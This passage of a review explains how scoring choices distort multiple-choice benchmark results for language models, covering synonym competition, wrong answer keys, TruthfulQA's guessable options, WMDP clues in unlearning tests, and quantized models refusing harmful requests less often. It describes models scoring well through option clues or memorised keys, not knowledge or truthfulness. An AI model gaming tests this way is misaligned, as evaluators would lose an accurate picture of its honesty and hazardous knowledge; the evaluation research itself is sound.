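Evaluators should treat these cases differently. A response that reached the limit provides little information about the model, so the evaluator should run it again with a higher limit. A refusal earns no point, but refusals should be counted separately because in medicine or law they are often better than wrong answers. A response that contradicts itself deserves no point, even when it contains the correct information. One model wrote that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then concluded "B. Africa", which would mislead anyone who read only the last line.

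Once the extraction program is good enough, few of the responses it fails to interpret are unfairly marked wrong. The BenchHub researchers read 160 responses that their improved program still couldn't interpret, and only two contained a valid answer.

### How synonyms divide the probability

Option-likelihood scoring needs no answer extraction, but it measures the probability of only one wording of each option. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so any probability the model assigns to a synonym of the key is unavailable to the key itself (Holtzman, West et al., *Surface Form Competition*, 2021).

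Suppose the question is where people go to see a new film, the key is "picture house" and one distractor is "concert hall". A model might give "cinema" a probability of 0.30, "movie theater" 0.20, "picture house" 0.04 and "concert hall" 0.06. The three correct terms total 0.54, nine times the probability of "concert hall". But the program compares only the probabilities of the two options in the test, 0.04 and 0.06, and marks the model wrong. Dividing by length wouldn't help, since both options have two words.

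Janeiro and colleagues propose a remedy called ParaEval. Claude Opus 4.6 writes up to five other wordings of every option, some short and some long. A program scores them all and keeps the best one for each option:

score of option *i* = maxⱼ log P(wording *j* of option *i* | question)

The option with the highest score counts as the model's choice. If "cinema" is one of the new wordings, the key scores 0.30 and wins, unless the concert hall also has a much more probable synonym. Adding up the probabilities of an option's wordings gave similar results, and it follows more directly from the idea that synonyms split an option's probability. Averaging the log-probabilities worked badly, because one awkward wording can greatly lower the score of an option that would otherwise win.

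Here are two real items from ARC-Easy with the log-probabilities that a one-billion-parameter model gave their options.

| Original wording | Log-probability | Best wording | Log-probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| predator-prey | −5.2 | unchanged | −5.2 |
| mutualism | −3.6 | unchanged | −3.6 |
| **parasite-host (key)** | −4.2 | parasitism | −0.5 |
| commensalism | −4.2 | unchanged | −4.2 |
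| the rate of the motion | −12.1 | speed of movement | −8.7 |
| **the direction of the motion (key)** | −7.2 | unchanged | −7.2 |
| the change in the amount of motion | −18.0 | how much the motion changes | −16.7 |
| the amount of distance traveled during motion | −20.8 | distance traveled | −4.4 |

On the item about ecological relationships, the model originally chose "mutualism" over the key, "parasite-host". ParaEval marks the model right because it gives "parasitism", a rewording of the key, about 40 times the probability of "parasite-host". On the item about motion, the model originally chose the key, but it chooses a distractor once that distractor is reworded as "distance traveled". Its original answer was right only because the distractor was clumsily worded.

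### Testing models trained on the same text

To measure the effect of wording, Janeiro and colleagues trained models on the same facts in different words. They trained English models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on a collection of web text, and Spanish models of the same sizes on a machine translation of it. The two languages had separate tokenizers, both designed so that a token covered about five characters.

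The smallest English model scored 5.3 points higher on ARC-Easy than its Spanish counterpart did on a translation of the test. About two thirds of that gap came from the prompt. The Spanish questions used the English labels "Question" and "Answer", and replacing them with Spanish ones reduced the gap to 4.0 points. Adding five solved examples reduced it to 1.8. With ParaEval, the Spanish model scored 0.3 points higher than the English one. On MMLU, ParaEval reduced the gap between the three-billion-parameter models from 3.8 points to 0.5.

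To avoid differences between languages, Janeiro and colleagues ran a second comparison, training another small English model on text that they had translated into Spanish and back. It scored 2.3 points lower than the ordinary English model on ARC-Easy and 4.4 points lower on HellaSwag. With ParaEval, the gap on ARC-Easy fell to 0.1 points, and the model trained on translated text scored about 1.3 points higher on HellaSwag.

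These results support the claim that wording distorts scores, but that conclusion depends on the models having equal knowledge. Translation can blur or lose facts, though three language models gave a sample of the Spanish training text an average of 4.5 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. If the Spanish models learned slightly less, a method that closes the gap would hide a real difference in knowledge.

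### Rephrasing only the key

Janeiro and colleagues also reworded the correct answer but not the distractors. The table shows the results for their English models.

| Model size and test | Original options | Only the key rephrased | All options rephrased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion, ARC-Easy | 72.3% | 79.9% | 70.4% |
| 3 billion, ARC-Challenge | 46.9% | 61.3% | 48.3% |
| 8 billion, ARC-Challenge | 54.4% | 68.2% | 56.7% |
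| 1 billion, MMLU | 33.3% | 62.5% | 34.0% |
| 8 billion, MMLU | 41.2% | 69.6% | 42.1% |

Rephrasing only the distractors instead lowered scores on the two ARC tests by about 12 or 13 points. Janeiro and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the errors under ordinary scoring comes from mismatched wording rather than missing knowledge.

A model that scores only 8 points above chance on MMLU can't really know the answers to 62.5% of the questions. A simpler explanation is that the extra wordings of the key gave the model more chances to pick it by luck. If six wordings of the key are scored against three distractors and the model has no idea which is right, one of the six will score highest 6 times in 9, or 67% of the time. The gain from rephrasing only the key therefore greatly overstates how often the original wording hid a correct answer.

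The items that changed when every option had new wordings give a better estimate of how often correct answers are marked wrong. On ARC-Easy, the smallest English model went from wrong to right on 102 items, about 4% of the test, and from right to wrong on 149, about 6%. If ParaEval's marks are correct, the original wording had lowered the model's score by about 4 points and raised it by about 6. These errors mostly cancelled out, so the total score changed by only 1.9 points.

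ParaEval's scoring is also open to question. Replacing "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile" with "Streak test" turns a description into a technical term, which may be easier to associate with a question about identifying minerals. The paraphrasing model also answers each question in its own words, and if the answer is correct, ParaEval adds that wording to the key's set, while distractors get no such addition. Human reviewers checked only 20 paraphrases in each language.

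The effect of wording also appears in larger models. Janeiro and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-OSS-120B. They scored 3.0 to 7.3 points higher in English than in Spanish on ARC-Challenge, and 4.7 to 6.9 points higher on HellaSwag. ParaEval reduced the gaps by 14% to 32%. Nobody had trained these models to know the same things in both languages, so the remaining gaps may be a real difference in ability.

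None of this applies directly to models that answer by writing a letter. The prompt shows them every option, and "C" is equally short whatever option C contains. A model that would have said "cinema" can still recognise "picture house" in a list. Wording can still influence its choice, as when Zhao and colleagues lengthened the options, but synonyms no longer compete with the correct option for probability. The ParaEval results therefore matter most for base models and for small models during training, where option-likelihood scoring is most useful.

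### How wrong keys limit the score

A scoring program can record a model's choice correctly and still mark a right answer wrong if the answer key is mistaken. Gema and colleagues found such errors in MMLU and created MMLU-Redux in response. Experts reviewed 5,700 MMLU questions across all 57 subjects and corrected the faulty ones.

Suppose that a share *e* of the items in a four-option test have a wrong key, and that a model truly knows the answer to a share *a* of all items. When it doesn't know the answer, it picks one of the three wrong options at random. Its recorded accuracy will be:

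recorded accuracy = (1 − *e*)*a* + *e*(1 − *a*)/3

The last term covers the rare cases in which the model makes the same mistake as the answer key. With 5% of the keys wrong, the results are:

| True accuracy | Recorded accuracy | Share of wrong marks given to correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 57.7% | 7% |
| 90% | 85.7% | 31% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 71% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

Errors in the answer key matter little when testing a weak model, because most of its recorded mistakes are real. But most of a very strong model's recorded mistakes are faults in the test, so someone who studies them to learn what the model still doesn't know will mostly find errors in the key.

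If a model scores 97% on this test, which is above the limit, at least 2 percentage points must come from items where its answer matched a wrong key. The model may have made the same mistake as the author or guessed luckily, but it may also have memorised the published answers.

Items with two defensible answers lower the limit too, though by less, because a model that can identify both will often happen to select the one in the key. The extra distractors in MMLU-Pro made such items more common.

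A surprisingly low score can also point to faulty items. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best score on the 350 Galician questions in INCLUDE-2.0, at 31.7%. It scored 56.0% in Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana with far less text online. Galician is closely related to Portuguese and Spanish, so poor language ability is unlikely to explain the low score. The questions may be unusually hard, but it's also possible that the answer key doesn't match the options or that the questions are missing passages they refer to. Native speakers had checked that the text of the questions matched the source documents, but this doesn't guarantee that every key was right.

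The stored responses could help narrow down the cause. If most models give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key is more likely to be wrong. If their answers are scattered, it is more likely that a passage is missing or the question is very hard.

### Keys that are right in only one country

Some questions have different answers in different places. The voting age is 16 in Cuba and 18 in Mexico, so a question in Spanish about the voting age has no single correct answer unless it names the country. Romanou and colleagues call such questions region-conditional. The category includes questions about traffic rules, court procedure, professional licences and topics on which national curricula differ.

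Romanou and colleagues' prompt names the country each question comes from, which settles the correct answer to most legal questions but works less well for disputed history, religion and politics. A country's exam board may treat one interpretation as correct, and a model that gives another loses the point. Romanou and colleagues accept this and describe the score as a measure of whether a model matches the stated regional context, not of which view is right. A wrong mark on such a question doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge, since it may know several interpretations and prefer a different one.

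### Correcting the key by majority vote

When most strong models choose the same option and the key is a different one, changing the key is quick and will often be right. But the models can also share a mistake, because they learn from much the same text. Epstein's clinical test included a question with an outdated key, where most models were right, and a correctly keyed question that eight of nine models answered incorrectly.

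A test of 1,000 items might have 50 wrong keys. Most models might agree on an answer other than the key for 45 of those items, and also for 40 of the 950 items with a correct key. Changing the key to the majority answer in all 85 cases would correct 45 keys and make 40 others wrong. The test would still have 45 wrong keys, five fewer than before. A model that always chose the majority answer would gain 8.5 percentage points, 4.0 of them undeserved. A better model that correctly answered the 40 items whose keys became wrong would lose points.

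This risk is especially high for questions about local knowledge. Romanou and colleagues call an item knowledge-dark if 23 models collectively do no better than chance on it in both the original language and English. Excluding region-conditional items, about 34% of the items about Ghana are knowledge-dark, compared with 13.6% across all countries. Romanou and colleagues consider missing knowledge the most plausible explanation.

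Missing knowledge alone should leave models close to chance, however. On about half of the knowledge-dark items about Ghana, the models did significantly worse than chance. Many models must therefore have chosen the same supposedly wrong option. They may have chosen a better-known fact from another country, or the key may be wrong. A vote among the models would look much the same in either case, and changing the key to match it would replace local knowledge with a common misconception wherever the key had been right.

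Agreement among models is still a good way to choose which items to check. Reviewers then need evidence that doesn't come from the models, such as the current version of a law or medical guideline, or the opinion of a specialist from the region.

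## Safety tests whose results depended on their options

Faulty answer options in a safety test can affect whether a model appears honest or dangerous and whether a safeguard appears to work, whereas in a test of general knowledge they mostly affect how capable the model appears.

### Paraphrased options in TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether language models repeat popular falsehoods. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people.

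In the main version of the test, the model writes an answer without being given options, and a person or a program judges it. To make judging easier, the test includes several true and false reference answers to each question, many of them paraphrases of one another. A multiple-choice version reuses these answers as options, with one correct answer and four or five wrong ones.

The paraphrases didn't initially help models find the correct answer, because option-likelihood scoring presented one option at a time and a model couldn't compare them. Several wordings of a falsehood may even have made the test harder, since each was another chance for a wrong option to outscore the correct one. The paraphrases became clues when other evaluators began showing models the whole list of options.

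Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) how well two simple rules work when the question is hidden. One rule is to reject any option that implies another. For example, the options for a question about whether water can turn into wine are a no, a plain yes, and two kinds of yes that credit miracles or Jesus. Only one option can be right, and if either of the last two were true, the plain yes would be true too, so the rule rejects both. The other rule is to pick the odd one out. For a question about staring at your reflection in a lake, five options describe dramatic events such as drowning, and the sixth is that nothing happens.

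On a sample of 256 questions, always picking the odd one out would score 73%. Using whichever rule leaves fewer options, and guessing among those, would score 79.6%, compared with 22.4% for blind guessing and 80.8% for the best published model result at the time. Turner thinks the 79.6%, which requires applying the rules perfectly, may be slightly too high. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 66.6% when it applied the rules without seeing the questions.

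### The two-option revision

Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, responded with a version that has only two options per question, so a model can't find the answer by ruling out options that paraphrase each other or by picking the odd one out. They chose each wrong option by hand to express the relevant misconception and, where possible, to match the correct answer in format and length.

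They also argued that earlier results were probably valid. Models' scores on the two versions were very highly correlated, and nearly all the models did better with two options. They reasoned that capable models would have done better on the old version if its extra options had contained useful clues.

This argument is incomplete because guessing also works better with two options. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers. Blind guessing on the rest adds about 9 points in the old version and 20 in the new one. The model could therefore gain up to 11 points from clues in the old options without scoring higher there than in the new version. So the comparison suggests that heavy use of the clues is unlikely, but it can't rule out moderate use.

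The options in the new version also contained clues to the correct answers. For *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B as a classifier that saw only the options. It was right 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Corrected for guessing, its score was 66%.

Some of that success may reflect factual knowledge, since many TruthfulQA options are complete statements that a model can recognise as true or false.

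*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of style alone with a classifier that received only six numbers for each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, how many words it has, their average length and how varied they are. The classifier correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false. Negation was the most useful clue; according to the project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The classifier judged each answer separately, while Qwen3-4B could compare two, so the gap between the classifier's 69% and Qwen3-4B's 83% doesn't show how much of Qwen3-4B's score came from knowledge.

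The true answer to many questions in a test about misconceptions is no, so a model that had only learned to deny whatever a question suggests would do well on the test without being truthful.

Namjoo and colleagues found that this kind of mistake can happen when researchers use TruthfulQA as training data. They trained classifiers to recognise true answers from the internal representations of nine language models, and tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs of answers in which the false answer had the style of a typical true one. The classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B chose correctly in only 26.7% of the pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had evidently learned style. After training on a cleaned version of TruthfulQA, it scored 45.0%, still no better than guessing. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly with the cleaned data. On another 131 pairs, written without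 regard to style, the cleaning made no significant difference to any classifier's score.

To make the cleaned version, a program repeatedly removed the pair that most strengthened the stylistic pattern, then looked for pairs it could put back without restoring the pattern. It kept 476 of the 790 pairs, and the six-number classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2%. The ranking of 14 open models on these pairs had a correlation of 0.915 with their ranking on the full set. Random selections of 476 pairs gave an average correlation of 0.961, and 8% gave less than 0.915. The stylistic clues therefore seem to have had little effect on how these models ranked. However, the largest model had only 14 billion parameters, and the remaining pairs may contain clues that the six features don't measure.

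The 83% means that a high score isn't enough to establish truthfulness, though it doesn't show that models with high scores are untruthful. Even a version without clues wouldn't be enough, because the score depends on both background knowledge and a tendency to tell the truth, as Evans and colleagues point out. A model that can pick the true statement when shown both might still repeat the falsehood when a user asks an open question. The original free-response version tests for that directly.

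### Guessable items in WMDP

Experts wrote the four-option questions in WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) to cover harmless facts related to hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Researchers use the test to check whether a safeguard has removed hazardous knowledge from a model, a process called unlearning, so a low score can be the desired result. Clues in the options can help a model answer correctly without that knowledge, making the model seem more dangerous than it is and the safeguard less effective.

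Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, found that the longest option was the correct answer in 42% of the 1,273 biology items. Gemma 2B, one of the small models they studied, scored 44.0%, about two percentage points more than it would have scored by always picking the longest option.

To make sure that the model knew an answer before they tried to remove it, Farrell and colleagues used only the 172 questions that it answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. This is a strict check against luck and a preference for certain letters, but it doesn't rule out choosing the longest option, which is the same in every order. When they hid the question, the model still got 39 of the 172 right in all 24 orders, and 72 right in at least 20. It was also likely to choose options such as "All of the above" regardless of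 the other options, and these are usually correct in WMDP.

If a safeguard removed every relevant fact from a model, and the model then always picked the longest option, it would score 42%. The usual correction for guessing would give (0.42 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or about 23%. A researcher would conclude that the model could still answer almost a quarter of the questions without guessing.

### Two new versions of WMDP

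For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without the documents that a filter had flagged as related to biological threats. They needed a better test because they wanted to show that the models trained on filtered text had never learned that material.

O'Brien and colleagues made two new versions of the biology test. For the first, they showed three other models only the options. Each model chose the correct option between 50% and 55% of the time, and all three were right on 405 items, or 32% of the test. Removing those items left 868. The second version doesn't list the options and instead scores each one by its length-normalised likelihood. They left out 197 items that need the list, such as those with "All of the above", which left 1,076.

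The table shows accuracy when the models could see the options.

| Training text | All items | The 405 items solved without the question | The other 868 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The filtered models scored 15 or 16 points above chance on the full test and 9 or 10 points above chance on the stricter 868-item version. The full test therefore made them seem to know more.

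The comparison with the unfiltered model changed much less. The filtered models kept roughly half of that model's margin above chance in both versions, with 54% and 58% on the full test and 53% and 49% on the 868 items.

The 405 removed items probably also tested some real knowledge. The strong filter lowered accuracy on them by 24 points, compared with 9 points on the others. Filtering out biology should have made little difference if models could solve these items only through clues such as length. The unfiltered model had probably learned enough biology to recognise which option was true.

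When the models couldn't see the options, the filtered ones scored at about chance level. These results alone would suggest that filtering had removed all the relevant knowledge instead of half. The format also affected how filtering compared with circuit breaking, a later round of training that disrupts how a model processes hazardous text. Filtering did slightly better without visible options and slightly worse on the 868 multiple-choice items.

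The filtered models may have relied on comparing options, or they may have recognised some answers that option-likelihood scoring missed because of their wording. In a test of hazardous knowledge, failing to detect knowledge is the more dangerous error because it makes the model seem safer than it is. A chance-level score without visible options is good evidence that a safeguard worked, but it would be more convincing alongside free responses.

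O'Brien and colleagues ruled out one other explanation, that the filtered models had seen too few multiple-choice questions. They gave one filtered and one unfiltered model extra training on almost 99,000 documents of such questions. Both models improved by about 2 points on the 868 items, which left a gap of almost 10 points between them.

### Removed knowledge that seems to return

To test whether a safeguard has removed knowledge or only hidden it, researchers often retrain the model briefly on related material. If its score rises again, they usually conclude that the knowledge was still there.

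That conclusion can depend on the scoring method. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that retraining restored the original accuracy under letter scoring, but that similar retraining didn't restore it when the researchers compared the probabilities of the options' full texts.

When a model's score rises after it is retrained following unlearning, one possible reason is that unlearning had disrupted how it chooses letters. After Farrell and colleagues applied a common unlearning method to Gemma 2B, it answered A on 62% of the biology questions, up from 25%. A model with this problem can score poorly on questions whose answers it still knows. If retraining fixes the problem, the low score understated what the model knew, but if retraining only makes the model better at using clues in the options, the higher score overstates it.

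An experiment in *Deep Ignorance* suggests that scores can rise without new knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology papers to contain false information, then added these versions to the training text. They expected this to lower the filtered models' scores, but it often raised them. They suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models use clues in the test. Some correct facts may also have survived the rewriting.

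Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, looked for more direct evidence in the cybersecurity part of WMDP. The longest option was the correct answer in 11 of the 21 questions on which retraining raised accuracy (52%), compared with one of the other seven (14%). A difference this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time, and Sondej and Yang checked length only after a language model had suggested a pattern in the same data. The result is a good reason to repeat the test with more questions, but it isn't conclusive.

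### Rescoring compressed models

Developers often compress small models by storing their numbers with fewer bits, so that the models can run on limited hardware. They may then repeat safety tests to see whether compression did harm. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge compressed eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters from 16 bits per number to 8 and 4. They took items from the original multiple-choice TruthfulQA and two other safety tests, and scored the same items in several ways. In HaluEval, a model chooses between a correct answer and a made-up one. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about people. Some of these questions don't give enough information to answer, so the correct option is "unknown".

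The table shows how 4-bit compression changed the HaluEval accuracy of one model, SmolLM2 1.7B.

| Scoring method | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Option-likelihood, average per token | +9.8 points |
| Option-likelihood, total | +0.8 points (not significant) |
| Letter, original order | −13.6 points |
| Letter, average of both orders | −7.3 points |

So compression made the model either better or worse at rejecting made-up answers, depending on the scoring method.

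Option length probably explains much of the difference between the first two rows. According to Namjoo and colleagues, correct answers in HaluEval average 2.3 words and made-up ones 11.2. Totals favour short options, so here they usually favour the correct answer. Across all the models and tests, the two calculations disagreed significantly about the effect of compression in six cases, all on HaluEval.

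HaluEval always lists the correct answer first, and some of the models chose mostly by position, so their letter scores depended on the order of the options. SmolLM2 135M scored 97.5% in the original order and 0.5% when Abbas and colleagues reversed it. Compression to 4 bits changed how often all eight models picked the first option, raising it in five and lowering it in three. Because the correct answer is always first, a stronger preference for the first option looks like an improvement in accuracy.

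The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA also lists the correct answer first. A significant effect of compression appeared in 10 of the 32 comparisons scored by letter and in none of the 48 scored by option likelihood. Abbas and colleagues attribute the letter results largely to changes in position preference, so those results are poor evidence that compression affected truthfulness.

On BBQ, the uncompressed Llama 3.2 1B chose "unknown" for 0.6% of the ambiguous questions with option-likelihood scoring and for 47.8% with letter scoring. The first result suggests that the model almost always makes an assumption about the people in the question, and the second that it avoids doing so about half the time.

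Before this comparison, Abbas and colleagues had scored every test by option-likelihood averaged per token, a common choice. On the rescored items, ten changes in accuracy after compression were significant under that method. Only one remained significant in the same direction under both other kinds of option-likelihood scoring, and it was on ARC-Easy, the science test included for comparison, not on a safety test.

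Random variation can't explain most of the disagreement between letter scoring and option-likelihood scoring. With TruthfulQA excluded, the changes found by the two methods had a correlation of 0.10. Given the noise in each method, the correlation could have been as high as about 0.77 if both had measured the same thing. The methods still disagreed when the letter scores were averaged over different orders of the options, so position preference was only part of the reason.

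Abbas and colleagues recommend scoring small models by option likelihood and accepting a result only if several ways of adjusting for length agree. They also advise evaluators to save the score of every option, because a record of only the chosen option can't be rescored later. The study included no models above two billion parameters, so larger models may be less sensitive to the scoring method.

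Their most consistent finding came from a test without answer options, in which they gave the models harmful requests and examined the written responses. Every method of detecting refusals showed that the 4-bit models, taken together, refused less often than the originals, by 3.5 to 4.7 percentage points depending on the method.
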